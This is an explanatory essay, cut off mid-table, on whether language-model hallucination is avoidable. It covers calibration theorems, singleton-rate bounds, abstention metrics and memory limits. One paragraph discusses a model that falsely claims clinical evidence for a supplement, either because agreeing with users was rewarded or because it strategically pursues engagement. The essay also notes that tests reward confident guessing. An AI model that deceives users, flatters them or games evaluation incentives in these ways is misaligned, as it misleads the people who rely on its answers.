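# Is fabrication an eliminable defect or a structural feature of predictive generative models?

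## What counts as fabrication and what it would mean to eliminate it

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Most of what they write is fluent and much of it is correct, but sometimes they fabricate, which means they state something specific, plausible and false in the same assured tone as the text around it. Most researchers call this "hallucination". Cossio (2025) notes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that in medicine the word means a sensory experience without an outside stimulus. Researchers disagree about whether fabrication follows from learning to predict text at all, or from how developers train, test and design their products, which they could change.

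In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of their paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Six months later, the same group asked three chatbots running newer models what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). One offered a statistical term, another an investment fund and the third a group-buying scheme. All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

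### How a model arrives at a date

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The random choice is called sampling, and it is why asking the same question three times can produce three different dates.

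The probabilities come from training on a large body of text. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make cross-entropy as small as possible. Cross-entropy is the average of the penalty −log p(x), where x is a piece of real text and p(x) is the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next word a probability of one half, and 5.9 if it gave a probability of 1 in 365. The penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

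Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. A sentence that begins "She was born on" normally continues with a date, so a good predictor predicts a date. With nothing to favour one day over another, it gets the lowest expected penalty by spreading the probability evenly over all 365 days. Sampling then picks one of them, and the result looks like a fact but is false 364 times in 365. Nothing in the objective marks a statement as true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the birthday research, explains that models are trained only on examples of fluent language.

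A model at this stage, trained only to predict, is called a base model. In post-training, developers train it further until it behaves like an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. A product may then add web search, a calculator or a program that checks answers. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training before anyone asked it for Kalai's birthday, so the even spread over dates explains only part of the episode. A full explanation must also cover why post-training did not teach the model to admit ignorance.

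### Errors that resemble fabrication

Some false answers contradict the prompt rather than facts about the outside world. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Researchers call such errors intrinsic, and they call errors about the outside world extrinsic. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the term "hallucination" was first used in machine translation for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any claim that the source document does not support, even a true one.

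Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher would count this reply as an error, but a researcher studying general knowledge would not. Liu and colleagues conclude that a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% means little until the people making it say what standard of truth they used. Fabrication is judged against facts about the real world.

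Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word for cases in which the model's internal picture of the world is wrong. This would exclude cases in which a model represents its own uncertainty but has learned to sound confident anyway. One of the main explanations of fabrication concerns those cases, so it is safer to define fabrication by the output and treat its cause as an open question.

A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text, such as a popular misconception or a conspiracy theory. Cleaner data would reduce these copied errors, but it would not help with Kalai's birthday, because the model could have produced all three wrong dates without any document containing them. Tests of factual accuracy often count copied and invented errors together. The theoretical arguments exclude copied errors by assuming error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect models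 trained on real, imperfect text to make more errors.

Deception is harder to separate from fabrication because both can produce the same words. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the information and continue with something plausible, it may have learned in training that agreeing with the user earns a reward, or it may be pursuing an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. They count only the last as strategic deception, and they stress that the sentence alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Other definitions also depend on what the model believes or knows. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false, and *Can LLMs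 Lie?* (2025) counts a statement as a lie only if the model knows the true answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays in three attempts, which suggests that it did not know the true one and so was not lying in this last sense.

### Calibration, abstention and coverage

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she announces. The statistician A. P. Dawid set out this standard in 1982, and researchers now apply it to the probabilities inside language models.

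Calibration requires much less than knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Similarly, a model that gives each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is calibrated, yet almost every date it produces is false. The theorems about base models use narrower versions of calibration, but they also rely on the fact that a calibrated model can generate false statements.

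A system can avoid the gap by abstaining, which means replying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer. Its coverage is the share of questions it does answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a test that grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper's ideal model gets as many questions right as it can and skips those on which it is not confident.

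A model can fabricate much less, without knowing any more, by abstaining more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate responses 38.8% of the time. But Llama fabricated in 30% of cases and Gemma in almost 59%, because Llama abstained far more. Other models in the test abstained too often for most purposes. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, declined 49% of the questions.

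### The same answers, three different rates

When a system can abstain, "the fabrication rate" can refer to more than one number. Suppose a system answers 500 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly on a 1,000-question test, and abstains on the other 200. Its coverage is 80%. The 300 wrong answers give three different rates, depending on the denominator.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate | What it measures |
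|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 300 / 1,000 | 30% | how often a person who asks something receives a falsehood |
| answers given | 300 / 800 | 37.5% | how often an answer, once given, is false |
| questions not answered correctly | 300 / 500 | 60% | how often the system gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one |

All three measures are in use, sometimes under the same name. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, uses "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, and separately reports wrong answers as a share of answers given. SimpleQA's "correct given attempted", which *HalluLens* (2025) explains, is 100% minus the share of answers given that are wrong, or 62.5% in the example. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 specialist questions, also report a "hallucination rate", but they divide by the questions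 not answered correctly, including those with partly correct answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of AI memory in healthcare, also divides by the questions not answered correctly.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. In the first AA-Omniscience results, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, which makes it look three times as trustworthy. As a share of answers given, leaving aside partly correct ones, about 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku declined to answer much more often, but the answers it gave were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

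The measures can give very different results for the same system. A system that answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly has a rate of 1% by either of the first two measures in the table and 100% by the last. Now suppose that the system in the table withheld half of its 800 answers at random, leaving 250 right answers, 150 wrong ones and 600 abstentions. Wrong answers would fall from 30% to 15% of all questions, and from 60% to 20% of questions not answered correctly, although the system would be no better at identifying which of its answers were wrong. They would still make up 37.5% of the answers given. That last percentage, together with coverage, is therefore the most useful for judging whether a system abstains in the right places.

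Every such rate also depends on the questions asked. Wei and colleagues collected questions meant to be hard for GPT-4, and Jackson and colleagues filtered theirs for difficulty, so neither test measures how often an ordinary user gets a false answer.

### Four claims about inevitability

People who call fabrication inevitable may mean any of the following:

- No system can answer every possible question correctly.
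- A base model must fabricate.
- A deployed system must fabricate.
- No one can hold the rate of fabrication below a chosen bound while the system still answers a useful share of questions.

Computability theory, the study of what any program can do in principle, explains why no model can answer everything correctly. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, whose theorems Cossio summarises, argue that for any computable language model there is some computable task on which it errs for infinitely many inputs. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) traces the case of forced yes-or-no answers to work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s. These worst-case theorems establish that unanswerable questions exist, but not how often people ask them.

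Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated base model must fabricate at a certain rate. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, restates that rate as roughly the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source did not appear in the training text. The result applies to models that predict their training text well, and it does not cover what developers can do to a model afterwards.

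A deployed system need not be a bare predictor, so it needs a separate argument. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never fabricates. It combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI similarly argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but that fabrication is avoidable because a model can abstain. The claim that every deployed system must fabricate is therefore false if taken literally, but such counterexamples are easy to construct. As Imamura points out, a system that always abstains avoids every error, and the substantive question is how much a system can answer without making any.

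The claim about bounds is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, but it is neither true nor false until somebody fills in the numbers. One has to choose the largest acceptable error rate, W/(C + W), the smallest acceptable coverage, (C + W)/N, and the population of questions on which to measure both. Here C is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and N the number of questions. "At most 1% of answers false, at 80% coverage, on the questions that patients send to a clinic" is a claim that evidence could support or refute. Eliminating fabrication in this sense means making it rare enough for a purpose, and a system could do that while still failing on infinitely many questions that nobody asks. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) cites a paper by Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang that takes roughly this position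 and whose title describes hallucinations as "inevitable but can be made statistically negligible".

Other positions concern the causes of fabrication more than the limits on eliminating it. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe fabrication as an unintended result of training objectives and of tests that reward guessing, not as an inherent deficiency of language models. Predictive processing theorists hold that the brain also constantly makes predictions about the world, and that error signals from the senses correct those predictions.

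## The statistical argument that models fitted to data must state falsehoods

The best-known argument that a base model must fabricate comes from Kalai and Vempala (2024). *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* assumes that the training text contains no errors, the world never changes, and the model writes freely, without prompts that might mislead it. The paper proves that even under these ideal conditions, a model that predicts the text well will still make things up, and that one can estimate how often by counting facts in the training text.

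The running example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat "sandwich" as likely after "tuna", because people write about tuna sandwiches. But a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole posts will mostly describe lunches that nobody ate.

### Counting the facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala suppose that each document makes at most one statement of this kind, and that the model learns from n documents drawn independently from one source. Their two main assumptions are that facts are sparse and that unseen statements are regular. Sparse means that for every lunch somebody ate, there are vast numbers of plausible lunches that nobody ate. Regular means that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in future text.

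These assumptions apply only to arbitrary facts, which no one can infer from a pattern. A model can get systematic facts such as 17 < 252,395 right by learning a rule, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to fabricate those.

The next step is to estimate the missing mass, the chance that the next document states a fact new to the training text. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents. Suppose that, of ten documents, four state one fact, three state another, and the remaining three each state a different fact. The singleton rate is 3/10, so the next document has roughly a 30% chance of stating a new fact. This works because if one of the ten documents is removed at random, its fact is missing from the other nine only if it was a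 singleton, which happens three times in ten. The estimate is crude with ten documents, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of documents.

Even a collection as large as the web contains facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers remove duplicates from training text, and that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once however large the collection grows. Minutes of public meetings, for instance, are full of details that nobody repeats elsewhere.

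The argument also needs a definition of calibration for a program that writes statements. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements to which it gives probability z have an average probability of z in the source. Different phrasings of one fact count as one statement. A model that copies the source's probabilities exactly is calibrated, and so is one that gives every conceivable statement the same probability. To measure miscalibration, one groups the statements by the probability the model gives them and replaces each probability with the group's average in the source. Miscalibration is the distance between the model and this calibrated version, on a scale from 0 to 1.

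With a singleton rate of 30%, the argument runs as follows:

1. About 30% of future text will state facts that the training text lacks.
2. A calibrated model therefore gives about 30% of its probability to statements outside the training text. Averaging within groups could shift some of this to familiar statements, but the unseen statements outnumber them so heavily that the shift is negligible.
3. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model has no means of picking out the true ones.
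4. So nearly 30% of what the model writes is false.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300·|F|/|H| − 7/√n

Here |F| is the number of facts and |H| is the number of plausible falsehoods. When facts are sparse and the training set is large, the last two terms are tiny. If half of all lunch posts describe a lunch that appears only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

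Kalai and Vempala construct a model whose fabrication rate is almost exactly this floor, so no one can prove a much higher floor from these assumptions. The model repeats facts from its training text most of the time and, at a frequency equal to the singleton rate, picks an unseen statement at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its fabrication rate never exceeds the singleton rate. They also warn that their theorem doesn't prove fabrication is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated.

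### Using a generator as a judge

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala generalised the argument with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, in the paper that opens with the request for Kalai's birthday. Their version covers prompts, the answer "I don't know", and errors of any kind. Its central idea is that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so whatever makes recognition hard must also cause errors in writing.

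To make this precise, they set up a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take the test. One looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement and accepts the statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|. The model's rate of errors when it writes then satisfies

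err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement written by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model, used as a judge in this way, gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Take all the statements whose probability under the model exceeds 1/|E|, and add up the probability that the model gives them. Then add up the probability that they have in real text. δ is the difference between the two totals.

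The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting an error and rejecting a valid statement. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the share of errors accepted is at most the total probability the model assigns to them. The share of valid text rejected is within δ of the probability the model assigns to everything below the threshold. Part of that probability belongs to errors, and the rest belongs to at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Since the accepted and rejected errors together have probability err, the two shares add up to at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. Their sum is also twice err_iiv, because each half of the test counts equally, and this gives the inequality.

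The earlier example of a stranger's birthday shows how tight the bound can be. There is one valid date and there are 364 wrong ones. A model that spreads probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It classifies all the wrong dates correctly and the true one incorrectly, which makes err_iiv one half. No date exceeds the threshold, so both totals are zero and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, while the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

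Ordinary training tends to make δ small. Suppose that the statements above the threshold make up 40% of real text but the model gives them only 30% of its probability, so that δ is 0.1. Raising the probabilities of all those statements by a common factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the cross-entropy, and δ equals the rate at which it initially falls. Once training reaches a minimum, this adjustment can no longer reduce the cross-entropy, so δ must be zero, provided that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. A δ of zero requires much less than full calibration, because the two totals have to match at only one threshold.

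The proof treats a model as a set of probabilities over whole statements, however the model computes them. It does not mention words, tokens or transformers, the type of neural network behind most current models. By this argument, a different architecture fitted equally well to the same text would have the same minimum rate of fabrication. This counts against the popular explanation that models fabricate because they commit to one word at a time and can be left with no true way to finish a sentence. People also utter one word at a time, and any set of probabilities over whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word.

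The inequality also covers errors that come from a poor model. A trigram model, common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two words before it. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues show that it must get at least half of such cases wrong. A model that reads the whole sentence does not have this problem. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But no improvement of this kind would let a model infer a stranger's birthday from text that does not contain it.

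### A floor for arbitrary facts

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into a number. Each question has a single correct answer, picked at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The N training examples sometimes give the answer and sometimes say "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

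err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, in which 20 million people's birthdays appear exactly once. The singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.55%. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or 1.46%. The floor is therefore about 18% minus δ. With only a million examples it would drop to about 7.7%, and with ten thousand the formula would give no floor at all.

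The proof, in the supplement to the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, treats the right answer to a question as if it were drawn at random after training. This is valid when the training data don't contain the answer, because the trained model then cannot depend on it. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, it will on average judge answers to that question no better than a coin toss. So err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass. Doubling this lower bound gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

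Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the floor. It memorises every answer in its training data, including the singletons, which appear only once. For any other question, it says "I don't know" as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the birthday example, its error rate is at most 20.1%. All its errors concern people whose birthdays it has never seen. The singletons matter only because they indicate how often such people come up.

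This also explains why a base model still fabricates even though it can say "I don't know." It abstains as often as people do in its training text, and people who write about a birthday usually know the date. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence to admit ignorance if its training text contains no such retractions.

### Whether real models are calibrated

The floor of 18% applies only if δ is small, so its relevance depends on how well calibrated real models are. The usual evidence is a set of histograms that OpenAI published in 2023, comparing GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Kalai and Vempala reprint the histograms but point out that choosing between A, B, C and D is not the same as generating statements.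 The histograms therefore don't test the kind of calibration that their theorem requires.

Later work comes closer to it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups a model's possible answers by meaning and finds that base models are calibrated over these groups, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. It also finds that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version trained further on examples of good responses were better calibrated than a third version that was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the responses people prefer. This pattern fits the explanation of why δ is small, because only the preference stage departs from objectives such as cross-entropy, which reward accurate probabilities.

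Researchers disagree about which part of post-training harms calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the harm to both instruction tuning, which trains a model on example responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat format, and asks whether the format itself is the cause. There is some evidence that it is, since these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

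The theorem's premise therefore describes base models fairly well but many finished assistants poorly. For an assistant with a large δ, the 2025 inequality may not set any minimum error rate.

### What giving up calibration achieves

If calibration forces a model to fabricate, abandoning calibration might prevent it. Nishant Das and Piyush Srivastava examine this possibility in *Innovation* (May 2026). They drop the calibration requirement but still assume sparsity and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They consider only how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training text, which they call the innovation rate.

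Suppose that at most K statements are true and that |U| statements did not appear in the training text. If each unseen statement has the same chance of being true, that chance is at most K/|U|, since otherwise the expected number of truths would exceed K. Favouring some unseen statements over others therefore makes no difference, and on average at least a fraction 1 − K/|U| of the innovation rate goes to falsehoods.

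For example, suppose there are 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements. Each unseen statement then has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. A model that gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements will fabricate at least 9.99% of its output on average. Das and Srivastava also prove a high-probability version, which here gives a fabrication rate of at least 9% with 99% confidence. Neither figure depends on whether the model is calibrated.

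A calibrated model has to produce new statements about as often as the source does, while an uncalibrated model can produce fewer and fabricates less only to the extent that it does so. A model that only reproduces its training documents or abstains never fabricates, but it is useless for predicting new text. More training text can shrink the missing mass and so reduce how often a calibrated model produces new statements, but it does not change the relationship between new statements and false ones.

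Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1 words. They trained models with n from 2 to 7 on 2,350 short customer reviews and counted how many of the generated texts were not in the training set. A human, who labelled about 900 of the texts, and four language models judged which ones were acceptable. For every judge, the share of unacceptable texts closely followed the share of new ones. But the judges assessed only whether a text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true. The experiment shows that simple models often write nonsense when they depart from their training text, which is weak evidence about the fluent falsehoods of modern models.

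### Experiments with singletons and miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, came closer to a direct test by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They used film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 records at a time. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost in a straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The fabrication rate could stay below the singleton rate without contradicting the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

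Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some training records more than once, which left the singleton rate unchanged. In training sets of 5,000 records, repeating 312 of them (about 6%) halved fabrication in some cases. They suggest that repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generates fewer of the uncertain statements, where most falsehoods occur. This agrees with Das and Srivastava's result, since a model that favours familiar facts produces fewer new statements.

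The results for neural networks were less uniform. Miao and Kearns wrote 10,000 synthetic biographies, each with a name, a birth date, an employer and four other details, and further trained four older transformers on them. In a data set with a singleton rate of about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each during the last stage of training. The fabrication rate of T5-Small, a small Google model, fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy at completing a particular fact settled near its earlier level, but would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

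Two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, responded differently. Repeating biographies late in training increased fabrication, and repeating them early reduced it by 8–10%. For the T5 models, early repetition did not change the final rate. Repeating biographies at both stages helped none of the four models.

These results support the predicted link between singletons and fabrication, but they also show that increasing miscalibration does not reliably reduce fabrication. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the fabrication rate, so lowering that bound does not guarantee a lower rate. Miao and Kearns add that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong, and that their method might harm its ability to learn general rules.

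### What the assumptions leave out

In the simplest version of the theory, a statement is true if the source of the training text could have produced it. Das and Srivastava give the example of a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia. Under this definition, the model fabricates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a correct one, and any error in Wikipedia counts as a fact. Kalai and Vempala regard this definition as a convenience and say that defining the facts separately would require more notation but give the same results.

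Sparsity matters more, and it fails for yes-or-no questions because they have only one wrong answer. The term |V|/|E| is then at least 1, which cancels the general bound. For multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound based on how well models of a given type can tell right answers from wrong ones. This bound has no calibration term, but it is no higher than the difficulty of that task, so it sets no minimum error rate for a model that can work out the answers.

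The argument depends mainly on the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern, which rules out inferring them from known facts. But if someone ate at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, it follows that they have eaten there at least once, even if that second fact never appears in the training text. Other patterns make an unseen fact only probable. For example, someone who has ordered the same lunch every day for a year will probably order it tomorrow.

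Kalai and Vempala relax the assumption by letting some unseen statements be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. Das and Srivastava do the same. The conclusion weakens quickly as r grows. In the example of 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, if r is 100, the most likely statements could have a 10% chance of being true. A model that produced only those would still be wrong at least 90% of the time. If r is 1,000, some unseen statements could be certain to be true, and the theorem no longer guarantees any fabrication.

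Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They show that the original assumptions leave a model almost no chance of stating a truth it has not already seen, which would make scientific discovery by any learning method practically impossible. They therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. If the frontier statements a model produces are true with average probability γ, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries per fabrication, which is one at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.9.

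On this account, singletons also indicate how much is left to discover. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a desired regulatory activity. They counted an output as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. Preventing a model from generating anything new would therefore prevent correct inferences as well as fabrications, and the number of each would depend on how much of the subject follows patterns.

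The theory also assumes that a model learns only from examples of true statements and gets no feedback when it writes something false. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce fabrication even in a model that continues to generate new statements.

Finally, the argument does not explain invented references, one of the most notorious kinds of fabrication. Chatbots invent books and articles, and lawyers have been fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases a chatbot had invented. Kalai and Vempala expect few real publications to be singletons, because authors, their institutions and publication indexes all list them. If so, there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to invent references. They suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store much else besides titles.

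## Arguments from limited memory, computability and breadth

A theorem from 2026 formalizes Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because their capacity is limited. Other researchers argue that fabrication is inevitable because of the limits of computation, or because it is difficult to produce text that is both varied and always valid. None of these arguments assumes that the model is calibrated, so they could apply to finished assistants as well as to base models.

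### Too little memory for too many facts

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, remove the problem of unseen facts by assuming a closed world, in which every statement outside the model's list of learned facts counts as false. There, a model could be informative and never fabricate, because it would only have to recognise whether a statement is on its list. Guo and Li ask how much memory this takes.

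Computer scientists call the task membership testing, and a well-known tool for it is the Bloom filter, introduced in 1970. The filter is a row of bits, all initially 0. To store an item, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the item into a random-looking position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an item, the program computes its positions and accepts the item if all the bits there are 1. This check always accepts a stored item and usually rejects any other, but it wrongly accepts an item that was never stored if other items happen to have set all of its bits. In exchange for these false acceptances, the filter needs much less space than a full list of the items.

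In Guo and Li's version, the items are plausible statements and the language model is the filter. The model gives each statement a confidence x between 0 and 1 that it is a known fact. The penalty is log-loss, which is −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact. The facts are arbitrary and sparse among the plausible statements. Guo and Li find that only one pattern of scores makes the best use of a limited memory. In that pattern, every fact gets the same high score and most non-facts get zero, but a fraction q of the non-facts get the same score as the facts. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

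The formula comes from a counting argument. Suppose that in a given memory state, the model accepts a fraction q of all plausible statements. If n facts are scattered at random among the plausible statements, the model accepts all of them with probability about qⁿ. Each memory state therefore works for only a fraction of about qⁿ of the possible lists of facts, so the model needs at least 1/qⁿ states to cover every list. Distinguishing that many states takes n·log₂(1/q) bits, which means that each extra bit per fact halves q.

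| Bits per fact | Fraction q of non-facts that pass as known | Dates out of 365 that pass for an unknown person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 46 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.0003 |

With 10 bits per fact, an average of 0.36 dates per unknown person, out of 365 candidates, pass as known. If each date passes or fails independently, the model has at least one wrong birthday that looks exactly like a remembered one for about 30% of unknown people.

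A confidence threshold cannot block the false dates without also blocking every fact, because the model gives both the same score. If training gives facts and non-facts equal weight, that score at 10 bits per fact is 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%, so a threshold of, say, 95% would accept both. Different weights would change the shared score but not q, which depends only on the memory. Giving doubtful statements a middling score that a threshold could catch would also take memory, and the theorem shows that rejecting some of them outright is a better use of it.

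A system can do better if it uses its memory differently from the start. Guo and Li also calculate how much memory a system needs if it makes yes-or-no decisions and may forget some facts. By their formula, a system with 10 bits per fact could trade coverage for accuracy by rejecting a fifth of its facts, which would cut false acceptances from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 10,800. Unless the system rejects everything, the memory needed to eliminate false acceptances grows without limit as the number of plausible falsehoods grows.

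To see whether trained networks behave this way, Guo and Li drew 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, called them facts, and trained small transformers (8,767 to 33,085 parameters) to tell them from other strings. Most non-facts scored near zero, but some scored high enough to overlap with the facts. The models used about 12% more information per fact than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. Giving more weight to recognising facts sharply increased the number of non-facts they accepted. However, the models were severely short of memory. In one run the theoretical minimum was 1.6 bits per fact, which corresponds to a q of about a third.

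In another experiment, Guo and Li froze Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters, and trained a small set of added parameters on 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, in others. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and correct check digits. Across twelve runs, the models used 14 to 22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off, and the runs with real ISBNs were as far above the minimum as those with random numbers. In both experiments, the models learned from labelled falsehoods and only had to judge statements, so the results support the theorem's account of recognition but do not measure how often a chatbot would write a false ISBN.

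Guo and Li argue that even models with many billions of parameters have much less space for arbitrary facts than their parameter counts suggest. Common training methods discourage pure memorisation, and grammar, reasoning and other regularities reduce the training loss more, so they take up capacity first. The parameters added to Qwen stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits in the small transformers. Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues on synthetic profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40% accuracy on entities that appeared four times in training. But the theorem cannot give a fabrication rate for a leading chatbot until somebody measures its bits per fact, and the rate is very sensitive to that number.

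The theorem supports the claim about bounds only for systems that keep arbitrary facts solely in a memory of fixed size. For a given coverage, such a system cannot reduce false acceptances below a certain level. Post-training can help only by giving those facts more of the memory or by reducing coverage. The argument does not apply to a system that looks facts up in an external source.

### Worlds built to contradict the model

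Some questions cannot be answered by any program, however much memory it has. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use this kind of limit to argue that no language model can be free of error. They treat a language model as any program that always finishes and gives an answer, and a "world" as a function f that assigns one correct answer to every input. A model hallucinates in a world if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong answer to at least one input.

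Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a table with a row for every model at every stage of training and a column for every question. Its top corner might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
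| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

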